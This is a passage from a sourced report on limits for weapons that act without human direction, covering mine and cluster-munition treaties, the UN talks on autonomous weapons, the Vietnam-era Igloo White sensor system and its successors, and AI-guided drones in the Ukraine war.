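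These commitments are easy to keep because no government admits to wanting anything else, and they apply only to the decision to launch. They don't set a minimum time for that decision or limit how much of the warning a machine may assemble. A president who approved a launch within ten minutes because a computer reported an attack would satisfy them, but he might not satisfy the stricter test that Hawley and colleagues proposed for Patriot crews, which requires conscious thought about the situation.

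## Treaties and humanitarian campaigns against weapons used in war

Commanders cannot order a minefield to stand down as they can a bomber crew, because an ordinary contact mine has no operator once it is laid. It explodes when a ship strikes it or a person steps on it, and it can still do so decades after a ceasefire. Mines are among the oldest weapons that act without human direction at the time, and governments have tried for more than a century to agree on limits for them.

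### The naval mine rules of 1907

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines around Port Arthur, a Russian base on the Chinese coast. The mines sank a Russian flagship and two Japanese battleships, but many broke loose from their moorings and drifted. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the delegate from China, which had been neutral, reported that drifting mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people in fishing and trading boats, some of them after the war was over.

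The conference adopted a convention on "automatic submarine contact mines". An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it, and an anchored mine had to become harmless if it broke loose. When the war ended, each country had to do its utmost to remove the mines it had laid.

These rules were weak. The convention prohibited mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a navy could avoid the ban by claiming a second purpose. Countries whose mines didn't meet the standard had no deadline for converting them. The convention also applied only if every country in a war had joined it, and Russia had not. In the First World War the two sides laid more than 200,000 mines. The US and British navies swept the enormous mine barrier they had laid across the North Sea, but they would probably have done this without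 the convention, because merchant ships needed to use those waters.

The 1907 convention was little help after a war because its rules applied only in wartime. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, but it had to rely on general principles instead of the convention.

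### How campaigners won a ban on landmines

Antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or touches a tripwire, were banned 90 years later. The campaign started with evidence from places where the fighting was ending. Surgeons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had treated mine injuries in Afghanistan and on the Cambodian border throughout the 1980s. In 1991 two human rights groups published *The Coward's War*, which estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb. Cambodia's factions signed a peace agreement that October, and refugees began going home across mined land. Military necessity was a weak justification for mines that maimed farmers after the fighting had ended.

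Six organizations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They included groups that cleared mines, fitted artificial limbs and represented American veterans of the Vietnam War. Survivors spoke at the campaign's meetings, and Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf in 1997.

Campaigners also had to answer the claim that armies needed mines. In 1996 the ICRC, which wanted a ban, published a study of 26 conflicts by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, who found little evidence that antipersonnel mines had decided any of them. That was a demanding test of usefulness, since a minefield that delays an attack by a day can matter a great deal without deciding the war. But the study made it much easier for a defense ministry to give mines up. Fifteen retired American generals and admirals also told President Bill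 Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible.

The official talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. In May 1996, they agreed only to partial limits on landmines. That October, Canada invited any government that wanted a full ban to negotiate one outside the CCW. At the final talks in Oslo, two-thirds of the countries present could adopt the text, and the United States failed to win an exception for Korea. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty.

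The treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's annual survey. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarizes the next edition, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, and 32 have cleared all their known minefields. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign, so it has an interest in the treaty's success, but it also reports that Greece and Ukraine still hold stockpiles in violation of the treaty.

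The casualties recorded by the campaign fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to 3,500 in 2013, but rose to at least 6,929 in 2025, of whom at least 84 percent were civilians. These totals include people hurt by other unexploded munitions. Of the roughly 6,300 casualties in 2024, MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025) attributes 1,540 to factory-made antipersonnel mines and 2,077 to improvised ones, which armed groups often make themselves. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who worked on the survey, called it "a post-war crisis" in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

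### Cluster munitions and the exemption for sensors

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area, and those that fail to explode behave much like landmines. In the summer of 2006 Israel fired as many as four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, most of them in the last three days of the war. People who returned to their fields and villages set off some of the unexploded ones. CCW members again could not agree on a ban, so Norway organized separate talks, as Canada had done. The Convention on Cluster Munitions opened for signature in December 2008. It has just over 110 members, which have destroyed nearly 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million submunitions.

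The convention exempts some weapons that find their own targets. To qualify, a munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms. Each submunition must be able to detect and engage a single target and have electronic systems to destroy or deactivate itself. For example, gun crews fire the German SMArt 155 artillery shell at an area rather than a specific vehicle. The shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they fall and fire at a vehicle if their sensors detect one.

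In this case, the negotiators of a humanitarian treaty accepted less human control in return for fewer unexploded bombs. They were trying to prevent harm to civilians over wide areas and after the war, and a weapon with two sensors causes much less of it than one with hundreds of unguided bomblets. This makes the convention an awkward precedent for banning autonomous weapons, but it does show that governments can write technical limits on a weapon's sensors and the number of targets it can attack.

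### The countries that left

Five countries near Russia left the Mine Ban Treaty in the winter of 2025–26, the first members to do so. They cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times. The plans in the table come from Human Rights Watch and The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

| Country | Withdrawal took effect | Plans for antipersonnel mines |
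| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia | 27 December 2025 | None listed |
| Latvia | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | Production of one million from 2028 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million from Polish manufacturers |

Lithuania had also left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first country to do so, because it thought it might need the weapons against Russia. Landmine Monitor (2025) lists 166 members of the mine treaty. Lebanon has since joined, and the five withdrawals bring the total to 162.

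Finland finished destroying about a million mines in 2015 and now plans to replace almost exactly that number. Poland's order would equal more than a quarter of all the mines that treaty members have destroyed. Under the treaty, these countries gave up their mines entirely while they felt safe, and records show that they went years without them. But they were not convinced that they would never need mines again, and they are now preparing to bring them back because the threat has returned.

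Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound by the treaty until the war ends. On 18 July 2025 Ukraine announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during its war with Russia, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Human Rights Watch says the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including some dropped from drones. If Ukraine still has these mines after a ceasefire, it will have to withdraw formally, destroy them, or go on breaking the treaty.

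The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and its policy has changed with the president. In 2014 Barack Obama limited American use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump lifted the limit in January 2020 because, the White House said, it could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage". Joe Biden restored it in June 2022, but in November 2024 he agreed to send Ukraine mines that become inactive after a set time. The Trump administration reversed the limits again in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The article also quotes the campaign's finding, based on outside researchers' analysis of images, that US aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty doesn't prohibit antivehicle mines, so even a member could have used them without violating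 it.

### Whether the bans changed the conduct of non-members

Campaigners have long argued that a ban can shame countries that refuse to join it, and their best example is the American record on antipersonnel mines before 2020. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the United States, though outside the treaty banning these mines, gradually stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpile. It almost never used them after the 1991 Gulf War. The number of countries producing them also fell from more than 50 to about a dozen, and legal exports nearly stopped.

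The treaty was only partly responsible. Congress stopped American exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, though the same public concern about mines led to both. American forces then spent most of the next 25 years fighting enemies that could not launch the mass attacks minefields are meant to slow, so they lost little by giving up mines.

The ban had much less influence where armies were fighting over territory. Human Rights Watch lists Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as non-members that used antipersonnel mines in the latest reporting period. Myanmar had 1,891 recorded casualties in 2025, more than any other country. Similarly, the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, even though many of its NATO allies had banned them. The bans seem to have made these weapons harder to buy and more embarrassing to use, which was enough to influence a government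 with little need for them. But a member that felt threatened could behave much like a non-member, as Ukraine has done.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons has followed the landmine campaign closely, but has not yet produced a treaty. CCW members agreed to discuss the subject in 2013 and held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts then took over. In December 2021 a review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, said committed countries should start a process outside the CCW, like those on landmines and cluster bombs, as Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu* reported. Those countries continued the talks within the CCW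 instead.

In 2023 CCW members told the experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement by the next review conference, in 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the group would meet for only ten days a year and still needed consensus to adopt its report. Support for negotiations has grown since then. Stop Killer Robots (2025, 2026) reports that 42 countries said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, and that the number was over 70 by August 2026.

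The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only after weakening it. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement for a person to check AI-selected targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted a treaty within a year, while the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the majority gave way during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases had been removed because Russia objected. Løvold works for Lex International,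 which wants a treaty, but the conference's president, Julien Thöni, also said that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons over two years. The experts will also recommend its legal status, so it may or may not be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Nakamitsu's view is easier to defend if the result is compared with 2021, when the conference only sent the subject back to the experts. But Russia and the United States can still block a binding text in 2028, as they could in 2026.

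It is unclear how large a majority supports a treaty. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported around 100 supporters of the move and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures. WGCU included France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. But Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing a Guardian report, listed both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Several of these countries are developing such weapons, so more than the three best-known opponents might decline to join an outside treaty.

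### Counting mines and checking software

The comparison with landmines is weakest on verification. A member of the Mine Ban Treaty can gather its mines, count them and blow them up in front of witnesses. But an army has good reasons to keep equipment in which autonomy may be only a setting, like the veto setting on the hypothetical port battery.

A country that has destroyed its stockpile of mines has to manufacture more before it can use them again, which gives other countries some warning. Finland left the mine treaty in January 2026 but doesn't plan to start production until 2028. Polish manufacturers could begin by the end of 2026, about ten months after Poland's withdrawal. A change of software might give no warning. Suppose a treaty allows attack drones only if an operator approves each target. Inspectors could test 500 of a country's 10,000 drones and find that every one waits for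 approval, and that night the army could install an update that removes the approval step from all 10,000.

Battlefield evidence would be ambiguous too. An expert can usually identify a mine's type, but a weapon's wreckage doesn't show whether an operator approved the strike. Its electronic log might, if it survives, but the army that fired the weapon controls most such records and could alter them. Governments also disagree about what to restrict. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* noted in 2021 that the scope of any limits was unclear because AI has both civilian and military uses.

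The mine treaty already covers a weapon whose legality depends on how soldiers set it up. The Claymore, an above-ground mine that fires steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier sets it off by remote control but illegal with a tripwire. Some members have destroyed their tripwire parts or altered the mines so that only an operator can fire them. These members applied a rule about use by changing the equipment, which an outsider can check.

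Engineers could do something similar with a drone by fitting a separate circuit that arms the warhead only when it receives an operator's signal. A mechanic with enough time could bypass the circuit, but a software update could not. The drone would then depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and jamming is one reason armies want autonomy, as the drones now used in Ukraine show. An army would also have to let foreigners examine some of its most secret electronics.

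Supporters of a treaty can reply that most laws of war work without inspections. Nobody monitors every soldier to make sure he doesn't shoot prisoners, yet the rule against it affects training, orders and trials. The Mine Ban Treaty has no permanent inspectors. Members report on their own stockpiles, and the campaign's researchers compare the reports with other evidence. CCW members also banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, although armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The protocol prohibits only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

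The reply is strongest for the weapons the ICRC wants to prohibit, those with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly. An army that accepted these bans would have to write them into its purchase contracts, manuals and training, and some of its own people would notice if it broke them. The reply is weaker for the broader demand for human control. An army can keep someone at the console and claim to have met that demand, as the Patriot crews' experience showed. The laser ban also came before any army depended on blinding weapons, whereas Brazil's delegate in Geneva said countries were already using autonomous weapons.

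Campaigners have a better answer to the objection that a treaty would take too long. Bonnie Docherty, an arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, rejected the American five-year proposal, arguing that countries can agree on a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. The landmine talks took about that long once they left the CCW. Løvold now wants supporters to move talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW too. In October, 163 countries backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution on negotiating an instrument, according to Anews. Many of them might not sign a treaty that the largest military powers reject.

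A treaty without those powers could still discourage exports and influence a government with little need for the weapons, as the mine ban did. It would be least likely to hold when a member expected a war. The drafters could copy the clause that kept Ukraine from leaving the mine treaty during its war, but Ukraine made new mines anyway, and a country that only had to change a setting could break the treaty much faster.

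## Abandonment and return: the sensor battlefield of the Vietnam War

At the end of December 1972 the US Air Force switched off the computer at the center of Igloo White, a system for finding North Vietnamese trucks with sensors hidden in the jungle. No treaty required the shutdown, and the war went on for another month. By then the US Border Patrol was already using sensors of the same kind on the Mexican border. Ten years later, the Pentagon was testing a new system that connected distant sensors to computers and missiles. Igloo White's link to the border sensors is much better documented than its link to the missile system.

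### From a barrier to a network

The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a network of roads and paths through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, suggested a 160-mile barrier of minefields, barbed wire and ditches across Vietnam and Laos. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam and was looking for an alternative. *Igloo White* (Correll, 2004) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior commanders in the Pacific opposed the barrier, but McNamara went ahead anyway.

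The United States could not send large numbers of ground troops into Laos, which was officially neutral, so a group of university scientists called the Jasons proposed dropping sensors and mines from the air along that part of the line. They thought the system could be working in about a year, using mostly existing parts. McNamara set up a new Pentagon office to build it, with first claim on money and materials. The office designed equipment only for conditions in Southeast Asia, which cut the development time for most items from about six years to less than two, according to *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, a 1971 report by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

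The barrier was popularly called the McNamara Line. US Marines began building the part in Vietnam in 1967 but never finished it. In January 1968 commanders diverted its sensors to Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, where they helped direct air strikes and artillery. Only Igloo White, the part in Laos, went into full service.

### Machines that listened and people who decided

The most common sensor was a 25-pound metal dart that buried itself in the ground when an aircraft dropped it. It detected vibrations from passing trucks or people, and its antenna looked like a small plant. Other sensors carried microphones, and some of these hung in the trees by camouflaged parachutes. The Air Force dropped sensors in strings along a road so that a passing convoy would trigger them one after another.

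| Step | What the machines did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placing sensors | Nothing | Aircrews dropped them; the US ambassador to Laos approved each string |
| Detection | Sensors reacted to sound or vibration and sent a radio code | Nothing |
| Relay | Equipment on an aircraft overhead passed the signal to Thailand | Crews flew the aircraft and could interpret signals themselves if the link failed |
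| Analysis | Computers at Nakhon Phanom air base sorted the signals and matched them to a map | Officers judged whether the pattern was a convoy and estimated its size |
| Attack | Nothing, apart from instruments on the aircraft | Controllers assigned aircraft, a pilot usually looked for the trucks, and crews dropped the bombs |

A 1968 Air Force report, which Gizmodo quotes, describes one officer's analysis of the sensor data. He noted how long each sensor in a string stayed active, estimated that five trucks were driving north at 17 kilometers an hour, and passed this on for a possible strike. Aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes. The sensors couldn't pinpoint each truck, so crews bombed the whole area where the trucks should have been.

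Igloo White therefore automated surveillance but left people to decide whether to attack, much as SAGE did in air defense. The data relay was also less automatic than its designers had planned. The Air Force bought a small relay aircraft that could fly without a pilot, but put a pilot on every operational flight. *Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), an Air Force history written during the war, reports that in the system's first months, 40 to 60 percent of the data never arrived. By early 1969 the loss had fallen to about 17 percent.

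### How many sensors and how much money

Aircraft dropped more than 20,000 sensors in Laos, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. Correll describes a network of some 20,000 sensors, which sounds as if they were all operating at once, but batteries ran down after a few weeks and crews kept dropping replacements. Caine lists 3,397 sensors of the three main types for April to September 1968. At that rate, the Air Force would have dropped about 20,000 in three years, so the figure is plausible as a running total.

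Estimates of the sensor program's cost vary. Gizmodo says the military spent about $1 billion a year from 1968 to 1973. GAO found that the whole program for Southeast Asia, including special mines and bombs, cost about $1.6 billion over the five fiscal years to mid-1971, or roughly $325 million a year. The Air Force's share, which paid for the center at Nakhon Phanom, was about $680 million. These totals leave out military pay.

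*The War against Trucks*, by the Air Force's official historian (Nalty 2005), gives two figures that are hard to reconcile. It puts the annual budget at nearly $200 million, but also says that the United States spent some $2 billion to set up the barrier and at least as much again to run it. The larger figure presumably includes costs that the auditors left out, and it still comes to only about $600 million a year. Adding the bombing might bring the total to $1 billion a year, but the official records do not support that figure for the sensor system alone.

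### Trucks claimed and trucks destroyed

The Seventh Air Force, which ran the bombing, published claims for each dry season, when most of the traffic moved. Staff of a Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that most US officials, including Air Force officers, discounted these claims by about 30 percent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted them by 75 percent. Correll reports the claims and both discounts, and the last two columns are calculated from these figures.

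| Dry season | Claimed destroyed or damaged | After a 30 percent discount | After a 75 percent discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

Gizmodo reports a much higher Air Force claim, 75,000 trucks, and contrasts it with a CIA estimate that North Vietnam had about 6,000. The three seasons in the table add up to 36,000, so more than half of the 75,000 would have to come from other periods. The CIA estimate does not by itself disprove the claim, because North Vietnam kept importing trucks from its allies and could lose far more over several years than it owned at any one time. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark found that imports roughly matched the claims. But if crews had destroyed that many, North Vietnam would have had few new trucks left to replace those that wore out or to expand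 its fleet.

Double counting could explain part of the gap. The claims combined destroyed trucks with damaged ones, so a truck that was damaged, repaired and hit again would count twice. Two crews might also have reported the same burning truck. Nobody knows how often either happened.

False alarms sent aircraft to bomb empty jungle. Wind, thunder, rain and frogs all set off the seismic sensors. The North Vietnamese destroyed some sensors and deliberately triggered others by driving animals along the trail. They also hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool sensors that detected human sweat and urine. They didn't need these tricks on roads without sensors, and they were building a mile or two of new road a day.

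The sensors were probably better at counting trucks than the bombers were at destroying them. Caine cites a Seventh Air Force study in which the sensor counts came very close to what pilots saw. The Air Force was checking its own system, but pilots could at least see the trucks, whereas nobody could safely inspect the wrecks on the trail afterwards. GAO decided it wasn't feasible to judge the sensors' effectiveness objectively. Nalty, writing for the Air Force, concluded that its campaign had only inconvenienced the enemy.

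None of the published claims of destroyed trucks separate the trucks that Igloo White found from those found by other means. The most effective truck hunters were the crews of AC-130 gunships, who mostly used onboard sensors. So even a perfect count of destroyed trucks would not have shown how useful the ground sensors were.

### Why Igloo White closed

By January 1972 the Air Force was planning to disband Task Force Alpha, the unit at Nakhon Phanom, in May 1973. American troops were leaving the war, and commanders thought Igloo White too expensive and complicated to give to South Vietnam.

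On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. American aircraft left the trail for the battlefields, and Task Force Alpha needed other work. It had already begun listening for the diesel generators that powered anti-aircraft missile sites. In theory, analysts could locate a sound that three sensors had picked up, but only if they knew exactly where each sensor had landed. In one attempt, aircraft bombed a sensor instead of the generator. The unit then tried to find enemy guns by their sound, using more than 700 sensors at a cost of $5.2 million. This led to 204 air strikes, but the unit couldn't prove that any of them had destroyed a gun.

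The invasion also turned Congress against sensors. In 1970 Senator Barry Goldwater had called them one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder. Now Representative Joseph Addabbo asked why the Pentagon wanted more money for them when the enemy had crossed the border unnoticed. An Air Force colonel replied that the sensors had picked up the traffic but could not show that a full invasion was coming. Nalty thinks the change in the war did more than Congress to end Igloo White. Commanders expected no new truck campaign, so they brought the closure forward to 31 December.

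The ceasefire in Vietnam came four weeks later, so it didn't cause the shutdown. To watch for violations, the Air Force kept 39 strings of sensors along the trail and near the border between the two Vietnams, and replaced the computer with a simpler terminal. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, advised against relying on the sensors because of Igloo White's "lack of demonstrated results". A separate ceasefire in Laos ended the flights that replaced dead sensors, and the last batteries failed by mid-June 1973.

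The United States had not left the region. In March 1973 the Seventh Air Force moved its headquarters from Saigon into Task Force Alpha's building, where it stayed until June 1975. Igloo White closed mainly because the truck campaign was over and Americans were leaving the war, but its poor results also gave nobody a strong reason to save it.

The center was also easy to close because the Air Force leased the computer from IBM and had a one-year, $495,371 contract for maintaining the other equipment. By contrast, Project Maven's main contract already ran to 2029 before the Pentagon ordered the project to become a program of record.

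### Sensors on the Mexican border

The border sensors arrived before Igloo White closed, so they were a transfer rather than a revival. GAO reported in 1971 that the Border Patrol was using the devices developed for Southeast Asia and catching more people with them. According to Gizmodo, Robert Barkan wrote in New Scientist in 1972 that the Air Force's small relay aircraft had also returned to the United States to relay signals along the border. Barkan's article is weaker evidence than the GAO report, but both describe equipment that came from the war.

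The border suited the sensors better than the trail had. GAO thought they were most useful where any movement was suspicious, as it is on a remote stretch of border at night. In Laos a false alarm could lead to bombing, but border agents could drive out and look, so a false alarm caused by a cow wasted an hour of their time.

By 2012 the Border Patrol had more than 12,000 sensors on the Mexican border. These were newer devices, since the batteries in the Vietnam sensors had lasted only weeks. The agency had continued the practice of planting sensors where there were too few agents to keep watch, and it had a permanent budget to replace them.

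### The services keep a small sensor force

The armed forces also began preparing for later sensors while the war was still on. The Marine Corps planned three sensor units of 40 people each, to begin work in July 1971. The Army taught the use of sensors at Fort Huachuca in Arizona and set up a test center in Texas with 282 people. The Air Force and Navy ran their own courses. GAO described these efforts in a report published almost two years before Igloo White closed. For hand-placed sensors, then, the armed forces transferred equipment, people and doctrine directly, despite the closure at Nakhon Phanom.

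More recent commercial sensors are harder to trace to the Vietnam War. *What unattended ground sensors are currently available?* (Armistead, 2018) lists products from the United States, Britain, Sweden and Israel. Most still detect vibration, but engineers in several countries could have chosen that method independently, because trucks shake the ground. One American model weighs 11 ounces, runs for more than 180 days and can report to a control station miles away without a relay. The standard dart sensor used in Laos weighed about 36 times as much and depended on an aircraft overhead day and night.

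### Assault Breaker

In the 1970s NATO expected a Soviet attack on Western Europe to come in waves and wanted to destroy the later waves before they reached the front. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a program called Assault Breaker to show that this was possible without nuclear weapons. An airborne radar called Pave Mover would detect moving vehicles far behind the front. A ground station would calculate where they were going and direct a missile toward them. The missile would release submunitions that used their own sensors to find tanks. In a 1982 test in New Mexico, submunitions from one missile hit several parked tanks.

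Assault Breaker followed Igloo White's sequence of detecting, relaying, computing and striking, but radar replaced the ground sensors, and the two competing missiles came from the Patriot and Lance programs. It was also more automated, because its submunitions selected their tanks after launch, whereas in Laos a pilot had usually looked for the trucks.

Some evidence suggests that the lessons of Igloo White reached DARPA. Stephen Lukasik, its deputy director and then director between 1967 and 1974, told Gizmodo he had concluded that scattering cheap sensors on the ground and constantly replacing them made little sense. He preferred to put good ones on unmanned aircraft, which the Air Force had already used for reconnaissance over North Vietnam under the name Lightning Bug. But he was talking about drones, and he left four years before Assault Breaker began. His account shows that the agency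 had studied Igloo White's weaknesses, but not whether Assault Breaker would have looked any different without it.

The armed forces never fielded Assault Breaker as a single system. Its radar work led to the Joint STARS surveillance aircraft and its missile work to the Army's ATACMS missile, and US forces used both in the 1991 Gulf War. This is the closest thing to a revival of Igloo White, because the idea returned after a real gap, although the system itself did not.

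### What made a return possible

The Border Patrol could start quickly because factories were already making the sensors. Assault Breaker's engineers used none of Igloo White's parts, few of which would have been worth storing. By late 1972 the Air Force was running short of sensors, and Congress was withholding the money to make more.

Trained people were cheaper to keep. The three Marine units needed 120 people, while in October 1970 more than 2,000 Americans were working on sensors in Southeast Asia. The units resembled the small school that an army could run to preserve a manual skill, except that the skill they preserved was using the machine. South Vietnam had much less to build on. Its air force had 42 people experienced in reading sensor signals, and the 1972 invasion took the aircraft that were supposed to plant new sensors.

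A new mission helped only if the equipment suited it. Task Force Alpha took on two new missions in its last year and failed at both, because it had to locate a gun or generator precisely with sensors that had landed only roughly in the right place. The equipment suited the Border Patrol, which needed to know only that somebody was passing.

Cheaper sensors alone would not have kept Igloo White running. The daily cost of the standard air-dropped sensor fell by half between 1968 and 1970, from $32.20 to $16.10, but the system still closed. It was harder to cut the cost of the relay flights and the computer center, and later systems did without them. A small modern sensor can report over long distances by itself, and one radar aircraft can watch a large area without anything on the ground.

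An armed force that wants to be able to revive a system therefore gains more from keeping a small school and a frank record of what went wrong than from storing old equipment. The record may be harder to keep than the school. In 1971, while the sensors were still in use, Congress's auditors could not determine from the combat reports how much damage the sensors had helped to do.

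## Drone autonomy in Ukraine and Russia after a ceasefire

Igloo White closed because the Air Force expected no more truck hunting. Ukraine and Russia can't yet make a similar decision about their drones, because as of early December 2026 they have no ceasefire. Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi in November and agreed on a large prisoner exchange but little else, according to Scripps News' *Russia-Ukraine talks yield prisoner exchange but no major progress toward peace* (2026). On 3 December the US secretary of state told NATO diplomats that Russia was not serious about the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hyatt's *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports* (2026). A day earlier Jared Kushner, one of the American negotiators, had described "very, very positive progress" on security guarantees for Ukraine.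 In late November Russia's deputy foreign minister said that the next round had no date, according to Report.az's *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas* (2026).

President Volodymyr Zelensky says Ukraine is willing to stop along the current front line. Soha's *Tổng thống Ukraine đã phá vỡ một thỏa thuận "béo bở* (2026) describes a 20-point draft he published in December 2025 that went further. Both armies would pull back an agreed distance in the part of Donbas that Ukraine still holds, and international forces would prevent either from returning. Zelensky wanted a referendum on the plan after a truce of at least 60 days. Russia wants Ukraine to leave the area altogether.

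### What the drones do by themselves

Most attack drones in this war are small first-person-view (FPV) aircraft. A pilot steers each one into its target by watching video from a camera in the nose, much as the US Navy's TDR-1 operators did in 1944. Software can take over navigation, steering on the final approach, and the choice of target.

Navigation is the least controversial use of drone autonomy. A long-range drone can follow a route stored before launch, and some can stay on it without satellite signals by checking the ground below with a camera or altimeter. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most of the drones Ukraine sends into Russia fly pre-programmed routes, while some of those aimed at important targets stay under active control. That doesn't show how many could navigate without satellite signals, since a drone may still need them to follow a stored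 route.

*Terminal guidance* steers a weapon over the last part of its flight, after a person has picked the target. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), reporters watched a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, demonstrate it in a field near Kyiv. The pilot selected a moving car, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the stick. The drone flew to the car by itself. The system covers the last 500 meters, and dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone that carries it. The company's head, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective", but he offered no test to support that number. One flight at an old car shows only that the system works in easy conditions.

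Ukraine contracted for nearly two million drones in 2024, but only about 10,000 of them, roughly half a percent, definitely had AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Growth since then has been fast but is hard to measure. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) projected that the army would receive three million FPV drones in 2025. That year, the software company Auterion promised 33,000 AI guidance kits under a $50 million Pentagon contract, according to a Financial Times report cited by Euromaidan Press. Those kits would equip about one FPV in ninety, but other companies sell similar kits, so the true share was probably higher.

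The best sign that AI-guided drones are being used more widely is Ukraine's use of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of more than 200 km. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine launched over 10,000 Hornets at targets in Russia in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. If so, Ukraine used more than 5,000 AI-guided weapons of this one type in three months. In 2024, it is known to have ordered 10,000 AI-guided weapons of all types. The launch figure comes from one unnamed defense source. In *Lethal algorithms*, the weapons expert McAuliffe warns that nobody has reliable totals and that AI-guided drones still seem to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have used.

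Russia has gone further in making terminal guidance standard. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood drone, has a basic homing system. The software follows whatever moving, high-contrast object the operator locked onto, even if the radio link fails, but it doesn't identify what the object is. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, against some 400 of the far more expensive Lancet. These figures count launches and don't show how often the homing system guided a drone to its target.

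Russian manufacturers have made larger claims about autonomy that are poorly supported. ZALA Aero said its Lancet had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones and suggested that AI had guided the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person was steering. Kronshtadt has promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that Russia has used them.

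### Drones that choose the target

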